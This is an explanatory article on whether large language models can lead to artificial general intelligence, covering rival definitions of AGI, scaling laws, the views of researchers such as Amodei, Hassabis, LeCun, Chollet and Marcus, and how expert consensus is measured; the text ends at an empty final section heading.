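# Are large language models a path to AGI? What researchers and the public think, and how agreement among experts is measured

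## The question and its several meanings

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies that build LLMs say AGI is their goal, and researchers disagree about whether LLMs will lead to it. People on both sides say that most experts agree with them. These claims are hard to check because "LLMs will lead to AGI" can mean at least five different things, and "the experts agree" can mean about four.

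### What an LLM is, and what scaling adds

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters; the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers cut text from websites, books and computer code into short pieces called tokens. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the true next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have reduced it. This happens trillions of times. The average penalty is called the loss.

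Predicting the next word after "the capital of Burkina Faso is" requires a fact, and continuing a half-finished sum requires something close to arithmetic. In a September 2026 interview for Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this makes next-word prediction unlike chess or any other specialist task. After pre-training, a network only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers.

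Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters while the method stays broadly the same. The case for it goes back to a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI that loss fell smoothly as a power of the computing used, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing (2^20). The returns are therefore predictable but very expensive, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities appear at which loss. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call such laws highly predictive over a limited range and point to cases where the simple versions fail.

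Growth estimates from Genewein and colleagues show how loosely people use the word "scaling". Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, which together give the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three or more each year. Multiplying the three factors gives about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Only the first two factors are scaling in the strict sense. The third comes from changes of method, most of them small, so anyone who credits all recent progress to scaling is counting those changes as scaling too.

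Since 2024, developers have added a lot to text prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing the result with a known answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. An LLM trained in this way to work through a problem at length before answering is called a reasoning model. Developers have also given models tools, such as a search engine or control of a computer's screen. Agent software, often called a harness, gives the model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and repeats until the task is done. In its September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. OpenAI also attributed a 1.9-fold speed-up in computer tasks to the model's efficiency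 combined with an updated harness.

Does a model combined with tools still count as "an LLM"? Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, think evaluators should test the whole system, including its tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness (the software and tools around it), as if a person became smarter when handed a calculator. The wider dispute has a similar problem, because a researcher who said in 2021 that LLMs could not reach AGI was not picturing a network that spends an hour running code and checking its own results, and might or might not say the same about such a system.

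### How far the bar for AGI moves

Burnell and colleagues trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. It has never had one agreed definition, and the published ones differ enough to change the answer to whether large language models are a path to AGI.

Genewein and colleagues set a fairly low threshold, the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence, give each a tenth of the marks, and treat 100 per cent as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and none for storing new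 long-term memories. A score of 57 per cent does not mean that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to AGI, because the equal weights reflect a choice to favour breadth, and the missing memory ability could prove easy to add or could take decades.

OpenAI's Charter, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues measure human-level AI, which they expressly distinguish from "economy-level" AI, and they make no prediction about automation. A system could pass their test and still lack the specialist know-how needed for most paid occupations. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

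Two small choices of wording account for much of the difference between definitions of AGI. The first is whether a system must have most human cognitive capabilities or all of them. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires all of them, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The difference resembles the gap, in Burnell and colleagues' scheme, between a system that beats the median adult on all ten of the scheme's faculties and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. The second choice is whether physical abilities count. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, while *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes an earlier definition by Hassabis for excluding physical tasks such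 as locomotion. The absence of a robot that can clean a kitchen is therefore evidence against AGI only if the definition includes physical tasks.

### Five claims in one sentence

When somebody says that LLMs will, or will not, lead to AGI, the claim at issue is usually one of these.

1. Larger LLMs alone will reach AGI. More computing power, data and parameters are enough.
2. Scaling all current approaches will reach AGI. "Current approaches" is the wording of the survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. It takes in every present method, including robot control and logic-based planning as well as LLMs.
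3. LLMs plus a few new ideas will reach AGI. Something is missing, perhaps a way to go on learning after training, but the LLM stays at the centre.
4. LLMs will be one part of a different system. The centre will be something else, for instance a world model (an internal model that predicts how an environment changes), with an LLM attached to handle language.
5. Present systems already qualify.

Anyone who accepts the claim about larger LLMs must also accept the one about all current approaches, since LLMs are among them, but the reverse does not hold. A person can also reject both and still think that AGI needs only one more good idea. The difference between "LLMs plus a few new ideas" and "a different system" is a matter of degree, and nobody has fixed how many new ideas make a system different. Reasoning models have already made this ambiguity a problem. Someone who held in 2023 that LLMs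 needed a new method for careful reasoning can point to reinforcement learning as that method, while someone who held that scale was enough can answer that reinforcement learning is an old technique that developers have now scaled up.

Suppose a researcher works on memory in neural networks. She expects larger models to keep improving, but thinks they will never learn a job the way a new employee does, because their parameters stay fixed after training. She knows of no method that solves this, but expects someone to find one within ten years and build it on top of an LLM. She says no when asked whether larger LLMs alone will reach AGI, and no again when asked about scaling all current approaches. She says yes to LLMs plus a few new ideas. She hesitates when asked whether AGI will come from a different system, because the solution might be a separate memory network larger than the LLM itself.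 She says that whether present systems already qualify depends on whose definition is used. A reporter could list her among those who think LLMs are a dead end, based on her answer about larger LLMs alone, or among those who expect AGI from LLMs, based on her answer about adding new ideas.

Kahn reported from Davos in January 2026 that Hassabis and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun had both asserted that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis had said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", which is consistent with adding a few new ideas to LLMs, while LeCun wanted a completely different approach.

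Some academics, as well as some people in industry, claim that AGI is already here. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued this in a comment for *Nature*, which Erika Johnson of the same university summarised. They say it is unfair to require a machine to master every field or avoid every error, because no person does. They set out three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance across several domains, and revolutionary discovery. In their view, current LLMs have passed the first two, and nobody requires the third of people before calling them intelligent. Genewein and colleagues consider today's models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Both groups accept that the models are very good at many things and worse at others. They disagree largely about how even a set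 of abilities must be to count as general, which more benchmark results will not settle.

### What "consensus" can mean

"Consensus" among experts also has several meanings. In the weakest sense, it is a bare majority, such as 51 researchers in 100 choosing the same answer. More often people mean a large majority, though the threshold is a convention, such as two thirds or nine in ten. The 76 per cent of respondents in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI are a large majority in this sense.

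Agreement on a probability is different from agreement on whether something is likely, and counting "likely" and "unlikely" answers can hide it. Suppose that 100 researchers each give some route to AGI a 40 per cent chance. If asked whether the route is likely or unlikely to succeed, all 100 answer "unlikely", and a headline can truthfully report unanimous doubt, although each of them thinks the route has nearly even odds. Now suppose that 50 researchers give the route a 5 per cent chance and another 50 give it a 95 per cent chance. The average is 50 per cent, which none of them believes. Only the first group has a consensus, but distinguishing the two cases requires the spread of individual answers, because neither the count nor the average is enough.

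In the strongest sense, experts agree on a position when they treat it as settled. Geologists treat plate tectonics this way. Textbooks teach it as fact, new work builds on it, and a paper that denied it would have to explain a great deal. No claim about LLMs and AGI has this standing. Companies are spending enormous sums on larger models, while LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025, has founded a company on the premise that larger LLMs are not the path to AGI. Even when a very large majority of survey respondents agree, the field can be this unsettled.

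### How the dispute arose

Before LLMs, AGI was the goal of a small group on the margins of the field. Ben Goertzel, one of its pioneers, told Musser that in the 1990s people who talked of building real thinking machines were dismissed as cranks. The scaling results of 2020 changed this. That year OpenAI also released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Together, the scaling results and GPT-3 gave companies a basis for budgeting around the idea that making models larger might be enough to reach AGI.

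ChatGPT brought the question to the public in November 2022. GPT-4 followed a few months later, and Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft saw "sparks" of AGI in it because it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contrasts this view with François Chollet's 2019 objection that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize for AI reasoning, has since gone further and said that OpenAI set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived that remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, and *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) classed the systems of its day as "embryonic AGI",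 the first of three levels.

In late 2024 the argument turned to whether scaling had stopped working. The press reported that new models at the leading laboratories had improved less than their makers hoped, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall. By then OpenAI had already previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which scored higher with more reinforcement learning and more time on each problem, so developers had something else to scale. This quietened talk of a slowdown but did not settle who had been right, because pre-training alone may well have been running into diminishing returns, as the sceptics thought.

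Rival laboratories released their own reasoning models during 2025 and built agents on them that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether this model qualified. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that train such models, and who like Brockman had a commercial interest in the claim, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

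Astra also leaves the argument about routes to AGI unsettled, because both sides can cite it. Those who believe in scale can point to its training run, OpenAI's largest so far, which used more than 100,000 processors. Those who think LLMs needed additions can point to its ability to work directly inside other software and to the fact that, as Fried notes, it was the first OpenAI model whose training other models played a significant part in supervising. After trying Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

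## The positions researchers hold

GPT-6 Astra did not settle the argument, because researchers disagree mostly about what would still have to change before such a system had general intelligence. Some think more training would be enough. Others think it would take one or two new ideas, or a foundation other than LLMs. Still others think general intelligence is the wrong thing to ask about. Some researchers hold more than one of these views. Yann LeCun, for example, thinks that LLMs are the wrong base for human-level AI and that "general intelligence" is a bad name for the goal.

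### Present methods are enough

Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has argued this at the greatest length. In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he traced his view to a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much. Four are computing power, the amount of data, the breadth of the data and the length of training. Another is a training objective, meaning a score to improve, that stays useful however large the model grows. The rest concern keeping the calculations numerically stable so that a very large network doesn't break down during training.

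Amodei says that pre-training still brings gains and that reinforcement learning now behaves the same way. Scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points, and Anthropic sees the same pattern on many other kinds of task.

The next argument is that broad training produces general ability. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it predicted other kinds of text badly. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from contest mathematics to code and then to everything else.

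The last step concerns learning on the job. A model can learn a good deal from the text it is given, an ability researchers call in-context learning. A million tokens of such text would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei concludes that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his usual phrase for what others call AGI.

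Amodei put 90 per cent on reaching that point within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. His remaining doubt was partly about upheavals, such as a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, and partly about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also said he did not believe "we're basically at AGI". In 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "considerably further out" than one or two years, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it would probably arrive if the scaling laws hold for another year or two.

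Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help to build their successors. Chip manufacturing and training time limit the loop's speed. A month later he told Patel that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, up from 5 per cent six months earlier.

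Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, opposes the scaling view, even though its supporters often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Patel paraphrased his objection to Amodei, a system that could learn as people do would not need specially built practice environments to master Excel or a web browser. If companies have to build such environments, they may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agrees that models need trillions of words and people do not, but he calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He argues that a baby's brain already has structure from evolution, while a network starts from random numbers, so training has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in a lifetime. He says the practice environments give the model varied examples to generalise from, much as web pages did for GPT-2.

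Patel then gave a harder example, picking clips from transcripts of his interviews, which he has tried for years to do with LLMs. They do it about seven out of ten well, and he has no way to help them improve, whereas a human editor learns his tastes and his audience's over six months. Amodei replied that coding agents manage without this because they can read the whole code base, absorbing in minutes what a new employee takes months to learn. But as Patel pointed out, a code base is an unusually complete written record of what the worker needs to know. Few other jobs have one. Amodei also said that longer contexts are an engineering problem and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning (learning that goes on after training) within a year or two. Patel has the stronger argument here. Amodei may be right that continual learning is coming, but by relying on it he concedes that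 present methods are not enough for some jobs.

Adam Khoja and Hiscott make a more itemised version of the case in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). Khoja, who works at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the ten-domain definition of AGI on which GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. He and Hiscott went through the points that GPT-5 lost and sorted the advances needed to gain them into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" work is ordinary research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is something like the first reasoning models. A "paradigm shift" is on the scale of the pre-trained transformer, the type of network behind all current LLMs.

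They thought ordinary progress could close most of the gaps, and they cited trends for several. On part of a test of spatial reasoning called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent in August 2025. People average 88.9 per cent, so the gap between the models and people shrank by about 60 per cent in fifteen months. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 59.7 per cent.

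Khoja and Hiscott argue that some failures of large language models have shallower causes than they seem to. Models do worse than most people on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern test used to measure IQ. When someone describes the same puzzles in words, the best models gain 15 to 40 points and beat most people, which suggests that they reason soundly but have trouble seeing the patterns. Models also invent facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions on a test of obscure knowledge, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, so at least one company already knew how to reduce the problem.

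Two gaps fit this pattern less well. The first is in judging whether the events in a video are physically possible. On a test of this from Meta, the best models barely beat chance. Khoja and Hiscott have no trend to extend here, and say only that improvement through ordinary engineering "would not surprise us". The second gap is long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. They accept that closing it needs a breakthrough, but guess that one of the standard size will be enough. Khoja estimated a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He has since said that newer models made him more confident.

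The method can only reveal gaps that someone has a test for. A critic could accept every item on the list and still think the definition leaves out what matters most, whether that is having original ideas or handling objects. Khoja and Hiscott also include one breakthrough among their requirements, which puts them closer to Hassabis than their article's subtitle suggests.

### One or two breakthroughs short

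Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the structure of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in a wider reorganisation (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and said at the time that AGI was "close at hand" (ANI, *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role*, 2026).

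In an interview at Davos in January 2026, which Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he said that existing techniques had plenty of room to improve and that scaling them might be enough to reach AGI. If pushed, though, he would bet on needing one or two more big innovations. He named continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what is important, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He was certain that AGI would include large foundation models (networks trained on broad data, which can include images and video as well as text), and was unsure only whether they would be "a key component or the only component".

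Hassabis takes "general" to mean able to learn anything, and he treats learning as "synonymous with intelligence". In his view, a system whose parameters stay fixed after training therefore lacks something close to a defining feature of general intelligence. He does not think that putting more information into the context window makes up for this, because the model itself stays the same. He wants a technique that changes the model over time, which he says "has not been cracked yet". DeepMind's game-playing programs did learn continually, but a board game is far tidier than the real world, and he does not know whether those methods will carry over.

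Another gap is the ability to ask good questions. On the Davos stage with Amodei, he said that coming up with a conjecture worth solving is much harder than solving an existing one. He also explained that coding and mathematics have advanced first because a computer can check the output. Testing a prediction about a new chemical compound may take months in a laboratory.

Amodei and Hassabis therefore differ less than their predicted dates suggest. Both think large models will be central, and both name continual learning as unsolved. They disagree about whether a long enough context can substitute for a model that changes, and Patel's video editor would be a fair test of that. Hassabis's position is also imprecise. His list has at least four items, and he has not explained why one or two ideas should cover them all or how big an idea has to be to count. If very long contexts turned out to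 work, Hassabis could count them as one of his breakthroughs, even though Amodei could call the same result engineering.

Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast considerably during 2026. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years off, while on stage the same week he stood by his estimate of an even chance by the end of the decade. The two don't quite match, since the five-to-ten-year range only begins at about the end of the decade. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported his later forecasts in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026; roughly, "From three to five years to two to three"). In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years and added, "I'm updating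 nearer and nearer."

Counting from the date of each statement, Hassabis's estimate for AGI moved from 2031–2036 to roughly late 2028–late 2029. The earliest date moved up by about two years and the latest by more than six. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, warns that news outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates, so it is uncertain exactly how his estimate changed, but it did move earlier.

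The reason he changed his mind is less clear. In January his definition included physical skill at the level of elite athletes as well as cognitive abilities. In the October coverage he mentions only the full range of cognitive abilities. He also proposes an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If he no longer requires physical skill, some of the change in his predicted date comes from a less demanding definition.

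He has not said that the missing breakthroughs have arrived. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the October interview, reports that he still expects AGI to differ from today's models by thinking consistently and having original ideas. 澎湃新闻 cites the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, as one basis for the new estimate. Progress in drug design is weak evidence that anyone is close to solving continual learning. The October estimate is therefore compatible with his January view of the route. He may expect the same breakthroughs sooner, or now think that fewer are necessary.

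### LLMs are the wrong base

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to building human-level AI on text prediction, not to neural networks themselves. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works very well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much less so, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). At Davos he had explained the success of LLMs more bluntly by saying that "language is easy".

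The technical argument for this view is that the way LLMs predict text doesn't carry over to video. An LLM chooses the next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000, and can give each one a probability. Video has no such list. A small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which makes about 10^473,000 possible pictures. No system can assign a probability to each of them. If a network has to predict a single next frame when many are possible, it does best on average by blending them, which produces a blur. Most of the detail is also useless. For example, a driver needs to know whether the cyclist ahead will swerve, but not how every leaf on the trees behind will move.

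LeCun proposes a system that turns what it sees into a compact description and then learns to predict the next description rather than the next picture. The description keeps objects and their movements but omits details such as leaves. A world model is a function *f* that takes a description of the present situation, *s*, and an action, *a*, and predicts the next situation, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). With such a function, a machine can simulate sequences of actions, compare each outcome with its goal, and carry out the best sequence. Kahn reported that LeCun told his audience at Davos he could not imagine a system acting sensibly without being able to predict the consequences of its actions.

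As evidence, he notes that LLMs pass the bar exam, yet nobody can buy a robot that does the housework, and no car can drive itself everywhere in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. In talks since 2023 he has also argued that errors accumulate as an LLM writes. If each token independently has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance of *n* tokens without a mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

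The formula is correct, but it assumes that any mistake in a chain of reasoning is fatal, which is wrong for current systems. A model can recover if it detects the mistake and goes back, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so. Reasoning models now write far more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem and still reach right answers.

The argument from video is stronger, and Hassabis accepts part of it. He told Kantrowitz that a world model would be essential for long-term planning and for robots, but he thinks large models are already acquiring one. Google's video generator, Veo, can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene, so it must have learned something about how liquids and solid objects behave. Such generators also avoid the blur, because they sample one plausible scene instead of averaging over all of them. Google plans to merge these abilities with its language models.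 LeCun's objection to training on text alone therefore no longer applies to the largest laboratories. He can still answer that a planner needs correct physics, and that a clip may look right but get the physics wrong, which Hassabis concedes happens.

The example of the teenage driver is weaker than it first appears, because the few hours of lessons come at the end of a very long training. A seventeen-year-old has spent seventeen years watching things move, with a brain that evolution shaped for the purpose. LeCun could correctly reply that almost none of this training was text. That leaves what data to use a more open question than how quickly people learn.

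LeCun's concession about code and mathematics may matter more than any of these replies. AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, so if LLMs excel at both, they could speed up the search for whatever replaces them, as in the loop that Amodei describes. LeCun would then be right that LLMs are the wrong base for AGI, even though researchers had used LLMs to reach it.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, objects to what is counted as intelligence, and his objection would apply equally to a system trained on video. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what was built into it and how much practice it has had. An LLM that has read most of the internet is like a student who sees a thousand similar questions before an examination. Another student may get the same mark after seeing only three. The mark measures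 their skill but doesn't show which of them would cope better with a new subject.

Chollet built a test on this idea. Each puzzle in his ARC collection shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. The rules are different every time, so memory is of little use. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4o. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks but denied that it was AGI. His remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI, which Afifi-Sabet revived, dates from mid-2024, months before the o3 result, so it is not a verdict on the models of 2026. He blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of leading research, and LLMs for drawing attention and money away from other ideas.

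Defenders of LLMs have two replies. Khoja and Hiscott cite an experiment in which an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. A person would hardly notice the difference, so the test partly measures a model's perception. Amodei replies that models do learn new patterns from a few examples in context, however much training they needed first. Chollet counts that training and Amodei doesn't, which explains why they disagree about whether the inefficiency matters. A model that can do the task is enough for somebody who wants a useful machine, but not for somebody who expects the machine to face tasks without training data, which make up most of scientific discovery.

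### Neural networks need rules as well

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are good at learning patterns from examples but unreliable at applying a rule to cases unlike those examples. In an early demonstration, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When given 1111, the network answered 1110, because the last digit had been 0 in every example, whereas a person who has seen the same examples understands that the task is to copy and answers 1111. In Marcus's terms, the network lacks a variable, a placeholder *x* in a rule such as "output *x*" that works the same way whatever *x* is.

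Ordinary computer programs are built from such rules, and so was most AI before the 1990s. This kind of AI, called symbolic AI, does long multiplication without error but handles photographs and slang poorly, because nobody can write down the rules for them. Marcus wants to combine symbolic AI with neural networks, an approach known as neuro-symbolic AI.

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and past president of the AAAI, makes a similar argument in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article published on IBM's site around the time of the AAAI survey. Her evidence was that models could solve problems at the level of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal and then fail at sums a schoolchild could do. In the design she describes, a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. IBM's project is named after Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast,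 intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Jérémie Sublime of the Paris engineering school ISEP also sees fundamental weaknesses in current systems. In *The AI Race* (2025), he examined three families of modern AI and judged deep neural networks a poor basis for AGI because of their many limitations. He concluded that the danger lies in how people use and fail to regulate flawed systems.

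Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" is the standard answer. He observed that over seventy years, in fields such as computer chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, gained a little, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computing. Rossi's examples are also dated, because arithmetic is no longer the models' main weakness. By January 2026, models had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Hassabis was explaining why they still were not AGI.

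Marcus thinks the same progress supports his own side. Today's models write and run programs to get exact results, and a program is a set of symbolic rules. In 2025 he argued that the industry had adopted the neuro-symbolic approach without admitting it. He has a point, and some of the best-known successes in AI were designed as hybrids. Hassabis cites AlphaGo, which combined a neural network with a hand-written search procedure, and told Kantrowitz that he is very interested in such systems.

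Researchers still dispute where the rules should come from. Sutton's lesson counts against people writing them by hand, but not against a network that learns to write its own rules and pass them to a computer. If that is enough, Marcus was right about what AI needed but wrong to think that LLMs could not get it by themselves.

### Present systems already have general intelligence

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four San Diego scholars, argue in *Nature* that AGI is already here. They reason that people judge a colleague's intelligence by what the colleague can do across a range of subjects, without inspecting the colleague's brain, and that LLMs should be judged the same way. They add that a general intelligence need not have a human-like design.

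They answer the usual objections one at a time, and *Are Current Large Language Models Already AGI?*, a summary of the debate, gives several of their replies. They argue that a system can qualify as AGI without a body or independent goals. They respond to the complaint that LLMs know only words by saying that developers now also train them on images and other data, and that the models help with non-verbal work, such as suggesting the next steps in an experiment.

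Some measurements support their view. In a Turing test that other researchers at their university ran in early 2025, judges held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to identify the human. When GPT-4.5 had been instructed to play a character, judges chose it 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. A 2023 study of 591 language models found that models which do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it general intelligence. But the pattern in models can also be explained by differences in size and training data, since larger models trained on more data do better at nearly everything. A 2025 survey of the literature, described in the same summary, lists causality and memory among the things that LLMs still handle poorly.

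When Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to match Einstein would be superintelligent, Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein was human. His standard is what the human brain has shown it can do, not what a typical person does on a typical day. Chen and his colleagues can reply that this measures a machine against the best of eight billion people. Both standards are coherent, but they apply to different questions. Chen's applies to whether a particular system should be called intelligent, and Hassabis's to whether systems of that type have the same potential as brains.

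Amodei has a rougher test. He expects that once a company can run millions of copies of a general intelligence, the world will change so visibly that no one will need to argue about whether it exists. "We would know it," he told Patel, and so would everyone in Washington. By the four scholars' definition, he is describing something more than general intelligence.

### "AGI" is a poor concept or a poor goal

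LeCun dislikes the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is not general. In December 2025 he supported this with a calculation. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, an eye can send 2^1,000,000 possible signals. A visual task, at its simplest, is a rule that answers yes or no to every signal, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain has about 10^14 connections. If 32 bits describe each one, specifying the whole brain takes about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can carry out at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different rules, a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. LeCun says people seem general to themselves because they cannot conceive of the tasks they are unable to do.

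Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no finite system can be best at everything, but argued that a brain, given enough time and memory, could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute. LeCun's counting argument is sound but has little bearing on what companies are trying to build, because almost all of those 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks are random lists of yes and no that nobody would ever want carried out. When people ask about AGI, they mean the tasks that humans do or might care about, and a machine could do these while failing at nearly all the rest, just as humans do. This objection does not apply to LeCun's practical proposal. In the 2026 paper on "superhuman adaptable intelligence", he and his co-authors suggest judging a system by how quickly it learns useful new tasks, which is close to Chollet's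 position.

Rossi told Brodsky that people mean different things by AGI, and that she opposes it if it implies replacing humans, because she thinks AI should augment human intelligence. Choosing a definition would resolve the first problem, as Khoja did when he made his forecast about a particular score. Her second objection concerns what people ought to build, so no evidence about the abilities of LLMs could answer it. A researcher who shares it may decline to say whether LLMs lead to AGI, or may emphatically answer no, and it would be hard to distinguish that answer from a technical prediction in a survey.

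### What the holders stand to gain

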